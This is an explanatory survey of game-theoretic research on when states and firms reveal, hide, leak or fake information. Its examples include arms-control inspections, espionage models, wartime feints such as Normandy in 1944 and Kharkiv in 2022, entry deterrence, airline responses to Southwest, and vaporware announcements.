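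Earlier writers mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime rivalry, when political influence matters every year and war may never come. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if the state could duplicate that capability by other means, and if it doubts that the opponent could find a countermeasure.

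Suppose a secret jamming system would be worth 100 to its owner in a war, the chance of war is 5%, and revealing the system would bring a diplomatic gain worth 3. If the opponent would find a countermeasure 90% of the time, the expected loss from revealing the system is 4.5, which is more than the diplomatic gain, so the owner should hide it. If the owner has an even chance of developing an equally good replacement, the expected loss falls to 2.25 and the owner should reveal it. The owner should also reveal it if there is no replacement but the opponent would find a countermeasure only 40% of the time, because the expected loss is then 2. If the chance of war rises to 50%, all these losses are ten times as high and secrecy is better in every case.

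Besides prompting countermeasures, revealing a capability may help the technology spread, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Correspondence*. Timing can also matter. According to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), an American decision to reveal a disruptive capability during a crisis could have no effect or make things worse without better planning.

A state may also reveal a capability because it wants the opponent to respond. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* recommends revealing some American capabilities so that rivals spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. The Lotto announcer, by contrast, wants the opponent to buy nothing. Mahnken's approach works only if the opponent spends the money on something that does the announcer little harm. An essay in War on the Rocks cites the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft,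 the F-117 and the B-2, as successes against the Soviet Union. Confirming this would require knowing what the Soviet Union would have spent if the aircraft had stayed secret.

### Letting an inspector in

Arms control is another reason to reveal military strength. Two countries in an arms race would usually both be better off if they agreed to stop and saved the money, yet they rarely do, perhaps because each fears the other will cheat. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries don't allow such inspections.

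Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it. A workable deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspectors must see at least six of a country's ten bases to catch cheating reliably, but its rival would be tempted to attack after seeing four, no number of visits will satisfy both sides.

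Coe and Vaynman proved that without this conflict, two sides can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. If inspectors could see everything at no risk to the country they were inspecting, its rival would notice any cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal. The agreement would weaken neither side's military position, and both would save money while it lasted.

They then looked at negotiations in three periods:

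| What the limits covered | Could the other side check from outside? | What inspections threatened to expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Nothing, as none were needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No | British shortages and other secrets | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Other missiles and military technology | No agreement |
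| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under new procedures | The INF Treaty |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | No lasting agreement |

Between the wars, Britain had military weaknesses it wanted to hide. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only because other countries didn't know. The government also feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection if inspectors discovered the shortages. Warships were harder to hide, because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship during the years it took to build.

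Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The sites they most needed to see included Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, much as buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. But Iraq had another reason to obstruct inspectors, which was to protect the regime.

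There is good evidence that Saddam worried about inspections, but it is harder to show that he would have accepted them if they had posed no danger, or that the United States would then have left him in power. Investigators after the war thought that he also wanted Iran to believe he might have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, but if it is even partly right, inspections would have harmed him even if the inspectors had kept his secrets. They also note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending was caused by the fear of inspections.

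Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger by limiting what inspectors see, as they did for the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed visits anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating was still possible, but both sides judged that the sensor would catch enough of it. A trusted third party could also limit what is revealed by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the country had complied. This is harder for technologies with civilian uses, the subject of *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), because an inspector may have to look closely at a lot of ordinary activity to find the part that breaks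 the agreement.

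## Leaks, spying and false announcements

An opponent can learn a player's plan without the player's consent, through a stolen memo, an intercepted message or a spy. In a contest over a fixed prize, such a leak can't help the player whose plan gets out. How much it hurts depends on what the opponent learns and whether the player knows the opponent is watching.

### The cost of one leaked fact

Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games*, studied a small leak in a Lotto game over a single prize. The announcer draws its force at random, as usual. The opponent then learns from a sensor whether that force is above a fixed threshold before choosing its own. The announcer knows the threshold but can't tamper with the sensor.

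In one example, the opponent has 10 units and the announcer has 7. The opponent wins with probability 0.65 without the sensor and 0.735 with a sensor threshold of 13 units. The announcer's chance of winning falls from 0.35 to 0.265, so the one fact the sensor reveals reduces its payoff by about a quarter.

The announcer would lose more if it didn't adapt to the sensor. Without a sensor, it sends nothing 30% of the time and otherwise sends any amount up to 20 units. If it kept doing this when the opponent had a sensor, the opponent would win about 77% of the time. For example, if the sensor reported "above", the opponent would know that the announcer had sent between 13 and 20 units, and would stop wasting its own force on amounts too small to win.

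An announcer that knows about the sensor avoids small and medium forces. According to the formulas in Díaz-García and colleagues' proof, it sends nothing 57% of the time, just over 13 units 21% of the time, and between 13 and 26.4 units the rest of the time. A force below the threshold is a poor use of resources, because an opponent that averages 10 units can beat most forces it knows are under 13.

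A complete leak would be about twice as bad. If the opponent could see the exact force, the announcer would do best to send 20 units 35% of the time and nothing otherwise, and it would win only 17.5% of the time.

The sensor's value depends on where the threshold is. For the same budgets, the formulas give:

| Threshold | Opponent's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.710 |
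| 13 | 0.735 |
| 16 | 0.672 |
| 20 or more | 0.650 |

A sensor with a threshold of zero reports only whether the announcer has sent anything. Learning that nothing was sent doesn't help the opponent, which would have won anyway and isn't allowed to save its force for a harder fight. Even if it were allowed to, the announcer could defeat the sensor by sending a token force instead of nothing. A threshold of 20 units or more is above any force the announcer wants to send, so the sensor always reports "below".

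At 16, the report is also always "below", but the opponent still gains. The announcer would sometimes like to send more than 16 units but doesn't, because the sensor would expose them. A sensor can therefore help the opponent even if its report is always the same.

### Paying for information

Spying usually costs money. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) models an opponent who can pay an informant. The informant either reveals the announcer's choice or stays silent, and a higher fee makes revealing it more likely. In one game, the announcer picks one of two options and the opponent guesses which. The announcer loses 1 if the opponent correctly guesses the first option, 2 if the opponent correctly guesses the second, and nothing if the guess is wrong. Without an informant, the announcer picks the first option two thirds of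 the time and loses 0.667 on average.

If the informant answers half the time, the announcer loses at least 1 on average by choosing the second option, and it can never lose more than 1 by choosing the first. The announcer therefore chooses the first, safer option more often as information gets cheaper. At one of the prices that Young and Belmonte consider, it chooses the first option seven eighths of the time and loses 1 on average. The opponent never buys more than a 50% chance of an answer, however low the price, because it would have nothing to learn if the announcer always chose the first option.

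A spy can also be wrong. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), one player can buy a noisy report of the strategy the other has already chosen. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) describes two opposing effects in this model. The spy gains from knowing more, but a player who knows it is being watched can use the spy to make a commitment visible. Only the first effect matters in a contest over a fixed prize, but in other games a player may want an opponent to spy on it.

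Suppose an established firm, the announcer, fixes its response to a possible entrant in advance. If the entrant stays out, the firm gets 4 and the entrant gets 0. If the entrant comes in and the firm accommodates it, each gets 2. If the firm fights instead, the firm gets 0 and the entrant loses 2. An entrant that can't see the firm's policy expects the firm to accommodate it, so it comes in and both get 2.

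Now let the entrant pay 0.1 for a report on the policy that is right 90% of the time. In one equilibrium, it buys the report 59% of the time and otherwise enters without looking. The firm plans to fight 15% of the time. It then expects 2.12, slightly more than before, while the entrant expects only 1.4. The chance to spy has made the entrant worse off, because the firm now sometimes plans to fight in the hope that the entrant will find out. (The old outcome, with no spying and no plans to fight, is also still an equilibrium.)

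Solan and Yariv proved that in games of this kind, a player spies in equilibrium only if the other player's ordinary payoff differs from its payoff as a Stackelberg leader. Here those payoffs are 2 and 4. They also found that the player who spies acts as if the report were certain. The entrant in the example stays out whenever the report is "fight", although 39% of those reports are false. *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv 1998), an earlier version of the paper, described the same mixture of firms that fight and firms that accommodate when spying is cheap.

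The firm would gain much more if it could count on the entrant to spy every time. It would then always plan to fight and expect 3.6. Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano (2014), in *Entry and espionage with noisy signals*, studied an entrant that already owns an intelligence system. If everyone knows how accurate the system is, the established firm benefits from the spying, and benefits more when the system is more accurate. Tauman and Barrachina (2012) found in *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence* that the entrant would prefer a less accurate system. When only the entrant knows the accuracy, it instead does best with a perfect system. An established firm that doesn't know how much its rival can see has less reason to choose its policy for the rival's benefit.

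### Spies who hold back

A spy who wants to keep a source can't act on everything the source reveals. If the Allies had stopped every attack they read about in decoded German messages during the Second World War, Germany would have changed its codes. In Wang's model, the opponent always knows the announcer's choice but can deliberately guess wrong. The announcer counts the right and wrong guesses, and permanently ends the contest once its estimate of the opponent's success rate passes a limit.

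If the limit is one in four, a patient opponent settles into making one right guess for every three deliberate mistakes, and keeps this up forever. It prefers this to a quick gain if a success in the next round is worth more than about 82% of a success now. If the limit is one in two, it needs only one mistake per success, and the threshold falls to 62%. A leak used this way does less damage to the announcer in each round than one the opponent exploits at once, but it lasts much longer.

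Wang acknowledges that a real announcer would probably notice such a regular pattern. The announcer in Wang's model can also change its behaviour only by ending the contest. In Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the target can respond more flexibly, by sending fewer truthful messages when it suspects a spy is listening. If the spy does nothing for a while, the target becomes less suspicious and more truthful, which makes acting more tempting for the spy.

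### Lies that cost nothing

An announcer that knows its opponent is listening can also feed it false information. Fully rational players would ignore cheap talk in a contest over a fixed prize, but *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) showed that a lie can work if some players aren't fully rational. The paper starts with the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies pretended they would land near Calais, where the English Channel is narrowest, but landed in Normandy.

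Suppose the announcer can attack either Calais or Normandy, and the opponent can defend only one. A successful attack gains the announcer 2 at Calais or 1 in Normandy, and the opponent loses the same amount. An attack on a defended coast gains nothing. Without messages, the announcer attacks Calais one third of the time, the opponent defends it two thirds of the time, and the announcer gains 0.667 on average.

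Crawford adds players who follow simple rules. Some announcers always lie, expecting the opponent to believe them, and others always tell the truth, expecting the opponent to assume the reverse. Both expect whichever target they attack to be undefended, so they attack Calais, the more valuable one. Some opponents believe every message, and others always believe the reverse.

Suppose 40% of announcers are simple liars, 40% are simple truth-tellers and 20% are rational. Among opponents, 30% believe what they hear, 20% assume the reverse and 50% are rational. A rational opponent defends Calais whatever it hears, because most announcers attack there. A rational announcer therefore says "Calais" and attacks Normandy. This beats the rational opponents and the believers, for an expected payoff of 0.8. Saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais would beat only the believers, for an expected payoff of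 0.6. This may be why the Allies used Calais for the feint and Normandy for the attack, although Calais was the easier place to land.

The believers follow a rule of acting on the message. The rational opponent also considers the message, because a third of the announcers who say "Calais" attack Normandy and none of those who say "Normandy" do. It still defends Calais, because it would lose twice as much from an undefended attack there as from one on Normandy. It loses to every rational announcer, but its average loss is only 0.2 because four fifths of announcers attack the coast it is defending.

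The lie works only if there are enough simple announcers to hide among. If at least two thirds of announcers in this example are rational, the rational players on both sides randomise so that everyone, even the believers, gets the original 0.667. Crawford found equilibria of both kinds. The theory's weakness is that nobody can directly observe how many generals or executives follow such rules, so a historian could choose proportions to fit almost any successful lie.

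### Feints that use real resources

Armies and firms often support a false story with real troops or money. In *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006), the announcer divides one unit of force between two places, one of which is its real target. The opponent doesn't know which, but gets a report that names one of the places. The more force the announcer puts in a place, the more likely the report is to name it. The opponent then divides its own unit of force between the two places. The announcer wants as large an advantage as possible at its target.

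Suppose first that reports are quite unreliable. If a place gets a share x of the announcer's force, let the chance that the report names it be

1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³.

An announcer who expects the opponent to follow the report does best to put 79% of its force on the target and 21% elsewhere. The report then names the target 60% of the time. The opponent sends all its force to the place named, so the announcer's average advantage at the target is 0.79 − 0.60, or 0.19.

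The opponent can't gain by ignoring the report. If it ignored the report and split its force equally, the announcer would have no reason to use any resources on a feint. The announcer would send everything to the target, and the report would always be right. Hendricks and McAfee's model therefore has no equilibrium like those of cheap talk, in which the opponent learns nothing from the report and ignores it.

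If reports almost always name the place with the larger force, a small feint does not mislead the opponent. The announcer then chooses at random between sending everything to the target and sending slightly less than half there, with the rest as a decoy. The opponent puts three quarters of its force where the report points. The all-out attack therefore gives the announcer an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the decoy gives it about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The announcer would always use the decoy if the opponent trusted the report completely, and never if the opponent ignored it.

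The announcer does worst between these two cases. If the chance that the report names a place equals the share of the announcer's force there, each unit the announcer diverts from the target draws away no more than one unit of the opponent's force, and the announcer's average advantage is zero. Above that level of reliability, the announcer prefers even more reliable reports, because it can then produce the false report by diverting less force.

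Feints also occur in business. In the late 1870s, a group of Pennsylvania oil producers wanted to build a 110-mile pipeline around Standard Oil's transport network. According to Hendricks and McAfee, the producers carried out fake surveys so that Standard Oil wouldn't know which route to block. The pipeline opened in May 1879 and surprised Standard Oil, though the company bought it four years later.

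### Normandy, 1944

The Allied plan, Operation Fortitude, combined lies that took few resources with feints that took many more. According to Hendricks and McAfee, the Allies invented an American army group under General George Patton, with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. They broadcast coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept and passed false information to known German agents. They also held real manoeuvres nearby and dropped two bombs on the Calais area for every one on Normandy.

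The deception kept working after the landing began. The German high command believed the attack in Normandy was a diversion, and nineteen divisions stayed near Calais during the days when the Allied position was weakest.

It is hard to say how much of this the deception caused. The Germans already had good reason to expect a landing at Calais, so some divisions would probably have stayed there anyway. Hendricks and McAfee treat Normandy as a case of unreliable reports, in which the announcer sends most of its force to the real target and only a little to the feint. That fits the landing but fits the bombing less well, since two thirds of the bombs in their comparison fell on the decoy.

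Neither theory requires the Germans to have been foolish. A defender can rationally keep forces at Calais if an attack there is more likely or would do more damage, even when it knows the Allies have a reason to mislead it. If the Allies had been planning to land at Calais, they would have wanted the Germans to expect Normandy.

### Kherson and Kharkiv, 2022

In the summer of 2022, Ukrainian officials spoke openly about retaking Kherson, a southern Ukrainian city that Russia had captured in March. Russia moved troops south. Ukraine announced the start of its southern offensive on 29 August, and on 6 September it attacked thinly defended Russian positions in the Kharkiv region, in the north-east. Within about a week it had retaken most of the Russian-held territory there.

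Many observers concluded that the publicity about Kherson had been a trick. That September, Taras Berezovets, a press officer for a Ukrainian special forces brigade, told The Guardian that the southern offensive had been a large disinformation operation. His statement is the most direct evidence, but he made it after the Kharkiv attack had succeeded, when Ukraine had an obvious interest in making its success look planned and its opponent look foolish.

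Other evidence points to a more complicated plan. The New York Times reported the same month that President Volodymyr Zelensky had pressed for a single broad offensive in the south. His generals, like American officials, doubted it would work, and the military then proposed two. The southern offensive was also real. Ukrainian troops fought there for more than two months and entered Kherson on 11 November.

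Ukraine publicised its attack on Kherson, in the south, and kept its attack in the north-east quiet. Russia weakened the north-east by reinforcing the south. We can only infer whether Ukraine talked about Kherson to cause that movement or took advantage of it once it had happened. The announcement was true in either case. A true announcement of one attack can draw an opponent away from another, without the announcer having to waste forces on a decoy.

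### What a lie costs later

A successful lie gives the opponent a reason to doubt the next announcement, even an honest one. Suppose an opponent acts on announcements only while no more than a quarter of past ones have proved false. The announcer then has to make at least three honest announcements for every lie, just as Wang's patient spy makes three deliberate mistakes for every success. If the announcer lies more often, the opponent stops acting on any of its announcements, including the honest ones.

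Being believed can be worth more than the gain from a lie. When firms compete on quantity, for instance, a leader gains only if its rival takes notice of its commitment. A firm that nobody believes can still prove its commitment with a signed contract or a finished factory, which the rival can inspect, but it can no longer avoid that expense by giving its word.

The damage from a false announcement also depends on who finds out. *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006) reports an experiment in which people played against changing opponents and sent messages about what they intended to do. Some receivers could see what the sender had done in the previous round. Others could also see what the sender had said in that round, so they could tell whether the sender had lied. The extra information led to better outcomes when the signals agreed and worse ones when they conflicted.

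## Announcing entry, capacity and new products

An incumbent, a firm that already serves a market, wants other firms to believe that entering would be unprofitable. It may announce that it will keep its output high, build a bigger factory or launch a new product. A firm planning to enter has to decide how much notice to give. Economists can compare the theory of these announcements with records of fares, floor space and launch dates.

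### What it takes to keep a rival out

In the earlier quantity example, Q units sell for 12 − Q each and cost nothing to make. An incumbent with no competitors sells 6 units and earns 36. Another firm can enter, but must first spend 10 that it can't get back.

If the incumbent has made no binding commitment, the entrant expects each firm to make 4 units and earn 16. That leaves the entrant 6 after its entry cost, so it enters. The incumbent can't deter it by promising to keep making 6 units, because once the entrant is making 4, the incumbent earns 16 by making 4 and only 12 by making 6.

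If the incumbent has instead signed contracts to deliver 6 units whatever happens, the entrant can earn at most 9, by making 3 units. This doesn't cover the entry cost, so it stays out and the incumbent earns 36. The commitment costs the incumbent nothing, since it wanted to sell 6 units anyway.

When entry is cheaper, the incumbent has to bind itself to more. Against a commitment of q units, the entrant earns ((12 − q)/2)² before paying to enter, so the smallest q that keeps it out is 12 minus twice the square root of the entry cost. (An entrant that would only break even stays out.)

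| Entry cost | Output that keeps the entrant out | Price | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 15 |

If the incumbent instead let the entrant in, it would do best to commit to 6 units, as a leader does, and earn 18. Deterrence is therefore slightly more profitable when the entry cost is 1, but less profitable when it is 0.5. The two options earn the same at an entry cost of about 0.77.

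Deterrence can help or hurt customers, depending on the entry cost. At an entry cost of 1, customers get 10 units at a price of 2 if the incumbent keeps the entrant out, and 9 units at a price of 3 if it lets the entrant in. At an entry cost of 10, they get 6 units if the incumbent's commitment keeps the entrant out, and 8 if the entrant comes in.

### Capacity the incumbent wouldn't use

Many firms that can't sell their whole output in advance can still build a factory. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that an incumbent deters entry by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of that capacity stands idle while nobody enters. The investment deters entry partly because the incumbent can't reverse it.

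Idle capacity can look attractive to an incumbent. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 3 to build and nothing to run, and the price is now 15 − Q, so a unit still earns 12 − Q after the cost of capacity. With an entry cost of 1, the incumbent must make the entrant expect 10 units to keep it out. It could build and use all 10, earning 20. But if the capacity alone is enough to deter the entrant, the incumbent can run only 7.5 units, sell them at a higher price and earn 26.25.

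Dixit (1979), in a working paper that became the 1980 article *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined how decisions before entry shape what the entrant expects to happen afterwards. He argued that idle capacity deters nobody if the incumbent wouldn't use it after entry. AUEB's lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* trace Spence's result to an equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect, meaning it relies on a threat the incumbent would not want to carry out.

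In the example, an incumbent with 10 units of capacity would use only 6 after entry, and the entrant would produce 3 units. The entrant would earn 9, or 8 after its entry cost, so it enters. The incumbent makes a profit of 6, a third of what it would have earned by building 6 units and accepting a competitor.

Capacity can still deter entry, but only up to the amount the incumbent would want to use after entry. The incumbent has already paid for its capacity, so producing a unit costs it nothing more, while the entrant still has to pay 3 per unit. The incumbent would therefore produce 6 units, instead of the 4 it would produce if it had built nothing. This deters an entrant with an entry cost of 10, and the incumbent again earns 36. An entrant with an entry cost of 1 would still enter, even if the incumbent built more capacity.

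Idle capacity can be useful under other assumptions. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000), firms choose capacity first and then compete on price, with no time to build more. An incumbent may then hold idle capacity when it deters entry. Robles (2000), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, found that idle capacity can also be useful when demand is growing, because a plant that is too big this year may be the right size next year. Uncertainty about demand or costs makes deterrence less attractive, because the incumbent has to build more capacity than it would if it knew them.

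A threat to fight can also work without any investment if the incumbent has a reputation to protect. Imagine a chain store in 20 towns that faces a different possible entrant in each, one after another. Fighting costs more than giving way, so an ordinary chain would give way in the last town. A fight in the next-to-last town can't change that, so the chain would give way there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed that this reasoning fails if entrants have a little doubt about the chain's preferences. Suppose each entrant gains as much if the chain gives way as it loses if the chain fights, and there is a 1% chance that the chain prefers fighting. By their formula, the first 14 entrants stay out, because even an ordinary chain would fight them to keep later entrants in doubt.

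### When to look tough and when to look soft

An incumbent can also commit by cutting its costs, advertising or signing up customers, but investing more in these is not always better. In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified these cases by whether the investment makes the incumbent tough, which lowers the entrant's profit, or soft, which raises it. Their classification also depends on whether the incumbent wants to keep the entrant out or accept its entry.

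| The investment makes the incumbent | To keep the entrant out | To live with it, competing on quantity | To live with it, competing on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("puppy dog") |
| Soft | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

An incumbent that wants to keep an entrant out tries to make entry look unprofitable. MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) gives three examples. The incumbent should spend more than usual on cutting its costs, but hold back on advertising that enlarges the whole market, since the entrant would benefit too. It should also avoid making its product too different from the entrant's, because similar products compete more fiercely.

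Once entry is certain, the incumbent cares about how the entrant will behave. If the two firms compete on quantity, the entrant produces less when the incumbent cuts its own costs. If they compete on price, the entrant responds to the cost cut by charging less too, so the incumbent may do better to stay a little less efficient.

An incumbent that has to charge everyone the same price earns less from its existing customers whenever it cuts the price to win new ones, so a large base of loyal customers makes it reluctant to fight for the rest of the market. It should build a large base if it expects to share the market with an entrant, and a smaller one if it hopes to keep the entrant out. Rasmusen (2001) points out that Fudenberg and Tirole's advertising example relies on the unstated assumption that the entrant can't reach the customers the incumbent has already won.

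### How much notice an entrant should give

Notice of entry gives the incumbent time to make the commitments it has put off. In the first market, with an entry cost of 1, the entrant's profit depends almost entirely on who is bound first:

| What happens | Entrant's profit | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant arrives without warning and both choose output at once | 15 | 16 |
| The entrant gives notice and the incumbent binds itself to 10 units | 0 | 20 |
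| The entrant binds itself to 6 units before the incumbent can respond | 17 | 9 |

An entrant benefits from hiding its plan until it has committed to entering, and from revealing it afterwards. But many entrants can't commit in secret, because they need permits, staff, premises and customers. The incumbent may hear of the plan while it can still prevent entry.

Ramey argues in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* that an entrant that can commit to a large capacity may drive the incumbent out. This can happen if the incumbent has fixed costs that it would save by closing. There may then be two equilibria after entry, one in which the incumbent stays and one in which it leaves. A very large investment makes sense for the entrant only if it expects the incumbent to leave, so an incumbent that sees such an investment infers this expectation and leaves. To prevent this, the incumbent typically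 has to build less capacity at the start, which is the opposite of the usual advice.

### Two firms that want the same market

When two firms are considering whether to enter an empty market with room for only one, talk can help because neither wants both to enter. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies how much cheap talk can achieve in this situation.

If one of two firms enters a market alone, it earns 3 and the other earns 1. If both enter, each loses 2, and if neither does, each earns 0. When the firms don't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, each enters with probability 0.5 in equilibrium. Exactly one firm then enters half the time, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.5.

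Both firms could also say "in" or "out" at the same moment before they decide. If the messages differ, the firm that said "in" enters and the other stays away, and neither has a reason to do anything else. If the messages match, the firms face the same decision as they would without messages. Each would rather be the one to enter, so each says "in" five sixths of the time. Exactly one firm now enters in 64% of cases, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.92. A second round of messages raises the chance that exactly one enters to almost 67%, and further rounds never raise it above two thirds. Farrell showed more generally that cheap talk can't produce complete coordination if the firms have even a small conflict over who gets the market.

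The messages are useful only if the firm that stays out gains something from the other's entry. If it earned 0 instead of 1, it would never gain by saying "out", so both firms would always say "in". Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, calls this assumption crucial and suggests a case where it holds. The two firms also compete in a second market, and entering the first raises a firm's costs in the second, which benefits its rival there.

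Larger groups seem to find it harder to coordinate by announcing entry. In an experiment with four groups of 20 people, players saw how many in their group had signalled that they would enter a market, then decided whether to enter. When signals were free, people greatly exaggerated their intention to enter. Signals that cost money matched later behaviour better, but neither kind did much to improve coordination.

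### Waiting for Southwest

The expansion of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, gives researchers a rare chance to study the threat of entry separately from entry itself. Southwest usually begins at a new airport with flights to a few cities and adds others later. When it opens at an airport, incumbent airlines can see that it may enter routes from there to the rest of its network, even if it hasn't announced them.

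*How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) follows seven major American airlines from 1993 to 2004, using a 10% sample of domestic tickets. Southwest's chance of starting to fly a route in the next quarter was 18.5% if it already served both ends, compared with 0.25% if it served only one. The paper therefore counts a route as threatened when Southwest served both ends but did not yet fly it. There were 704 such routes, and Southwest had entered 533 of them by the end of 2004.

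By the quarter when Southwest was operating at both airports on a route but not yet flying between them, the incumbents' fares were 17% lower than they had been two to three years before. The drop eventually reached 29% once Southwest was flying the route, so more than half of it came before Southwest entered. The cuts seem to have started about nine months before Southwest opened at the second airport. Southwest typically announced a new airport about six months ahead so that it could sell tickets and hire staff, but people in the industry could hear of its talks over gates before that.

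Goolsbee and Syverson still found a 15% drop in fares after allowing for the same airlines' fares on unthreatened routes from the same airports, so falling costs at the airport don't explain the pattern. Incumbents also didn't cut fares at other airports in the same city. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, for example, fares on the equivalent route from O'Hare hardly changed.

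They found little sign that incumbents added capacity. The estimates for seats and flights were too imprecise to rule out an increase, but planes became fuller, which one would not expect if the airlines were flying spare seats to scare Southwest away. Dixit's objection may apply, since an airline can move a plane to another route after Southwest arrives.

Low fares don't bind an airline either, so they would have to influence what happens after entry in some other way, perhaps by building loyalty among frequent travellers. In an earlier draft, Goolsbee and Syverson found smaller fare cuts on holiday routes than on routes with more business passengers, who use loyalty schemes most. This pattern would also make sense for an airline that expected Southwest to enter and only wanted to keep its best customers.

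To separate the two motives, they looked at 223 routes that Southwest announced it would fly as soon as it opened at the new airport. They knew of no case in their sample in which it announced a route and then didn't fly it, so incumbents had little hope of stopping it. Here are the falls in fares on both kinds of route, again compared with two to three years earlier:

| Time | Southwest might come | Southwest had announced the route |
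|---|---|---|
| Three quarters before it opened at the second airport | 13% | 6%, not significant |
| One quarter before | 13% | 6%, not significant |
| The quarter it began flying the route | 21% | 18% |
| Three or more quarters after that | 29% | 32% |

The smaller early cuts on announced routes suggest that incumbents were trying to deter Southwest where they still could. If so, announcing definite entry may have hurt Southwest less than leaving incumbents uncertain on other routes, because a rival that can't prevent entry has less reason to prepare for it. But the figures are too noisy to settle this, and Goolsbee and Syverson couldn't rule out that incumbents made the same early cuts on both kinds of route.

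### Casinos, chemicals and paper mills

Casinos offer better evidence that incumbents use capacity to deter entry. Cookson (2018), in *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, studied how incumbents responded to plans for new American casinos nearby. Incumbents enlarged their buildings when the new casino's opening was uncertain, but not when it was assured. The average expansion, 2,300 square feet, was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the plan would fail.

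Casino floor space is harder to move than an aeroplane, so it makes a better commitment. The new casinos also faced other serious obstacles, and Cookson concludes that deterrence is most likely to work when entrants face such obstacles. An incumbent may only need to make a doubtful project slightly less attractive. We know less about how many of the failures the expansions caused, because incumbents may have been most eager to expand where they already thought the entrant was weak.

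An incumbent also needs the money to respond. In *Leverage and strategic preemption*, Cookson (2017) found that casinos with little debt expanded by 30% when they faced an entry plan, while heavily indebted casinos facing the same plans didn't. Share price movements when entrants withdrew suggest that successful deterrence raised an incumbent's value by 5%. An entrant might therefore worry less about giving incumbents early notice if they are deep in debt.

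The casinos may not be typical. Across 38 chemical industries, incumbents rarely built spare capacity to deter entry, and they invested much as entrants did.

All these incumbents had built something, or at least changed their prices, but a firm can also announce a factory it hasn't started. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied paper companies that announced new capacity and later either completed or abandoned the projects. Until construction is well under way, a company that announces a project may only be hoping that rivals will build elsewhere. Christensen and Caves also tested whether companies that usually finished the projects they announced were more likely to finish the next one, as they might be if they valued their reputation. They said their lack of information about the companies' track records seriously limited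 this test.

### Products that don't exist yet

Firms in the computer industry often announce products long before they can sell them. They want customers to wait instead of buying a competitor's product, and they may also want the competitor to give up developing one. People in the industry call a product vaporware if it arrives very late or not at all.

*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines when incumbents announce a new product honestly, lie about it or keep quiet. It assumes that neither the incumbent nor its rival is sure how large the market for the product will be, and that each has its own private estimate. The rival learns from an announcement that it will have competition, but the announcement also suggests that the incumbent thinks the market is worth having.

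The second effect can make silence better. Suppose a rival would have to spend 10 on development, and the market is equally likely to be large or small. The incumbent knows which, and will launch a product only if the market is large. The rival would earn 15 by sharing a large market and 4 by having a small one to itself. If the incumbent announces its product, the rival learns that the market is large and develops its own. If the incumbent says nothing until the launch, the rival expects to earn only 9.5 on average, less than the cost of development, so it doesn't develop a product.

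Now suppose everyone knows the market is large, but the incumbent has only an even chance of having a product ready. The rival would earn 8 if it had to share the market and 20 if it didn't. Without an announcement it expects 14, so it develops a product. If it believes an announcement, it expects 8 and gives up. An incumbent with nothing to launch would therefore also like to announce a product, to protect its existing sales. The rival can still do best by giving up after an announcement, as long as no more than one in six announcements is false.

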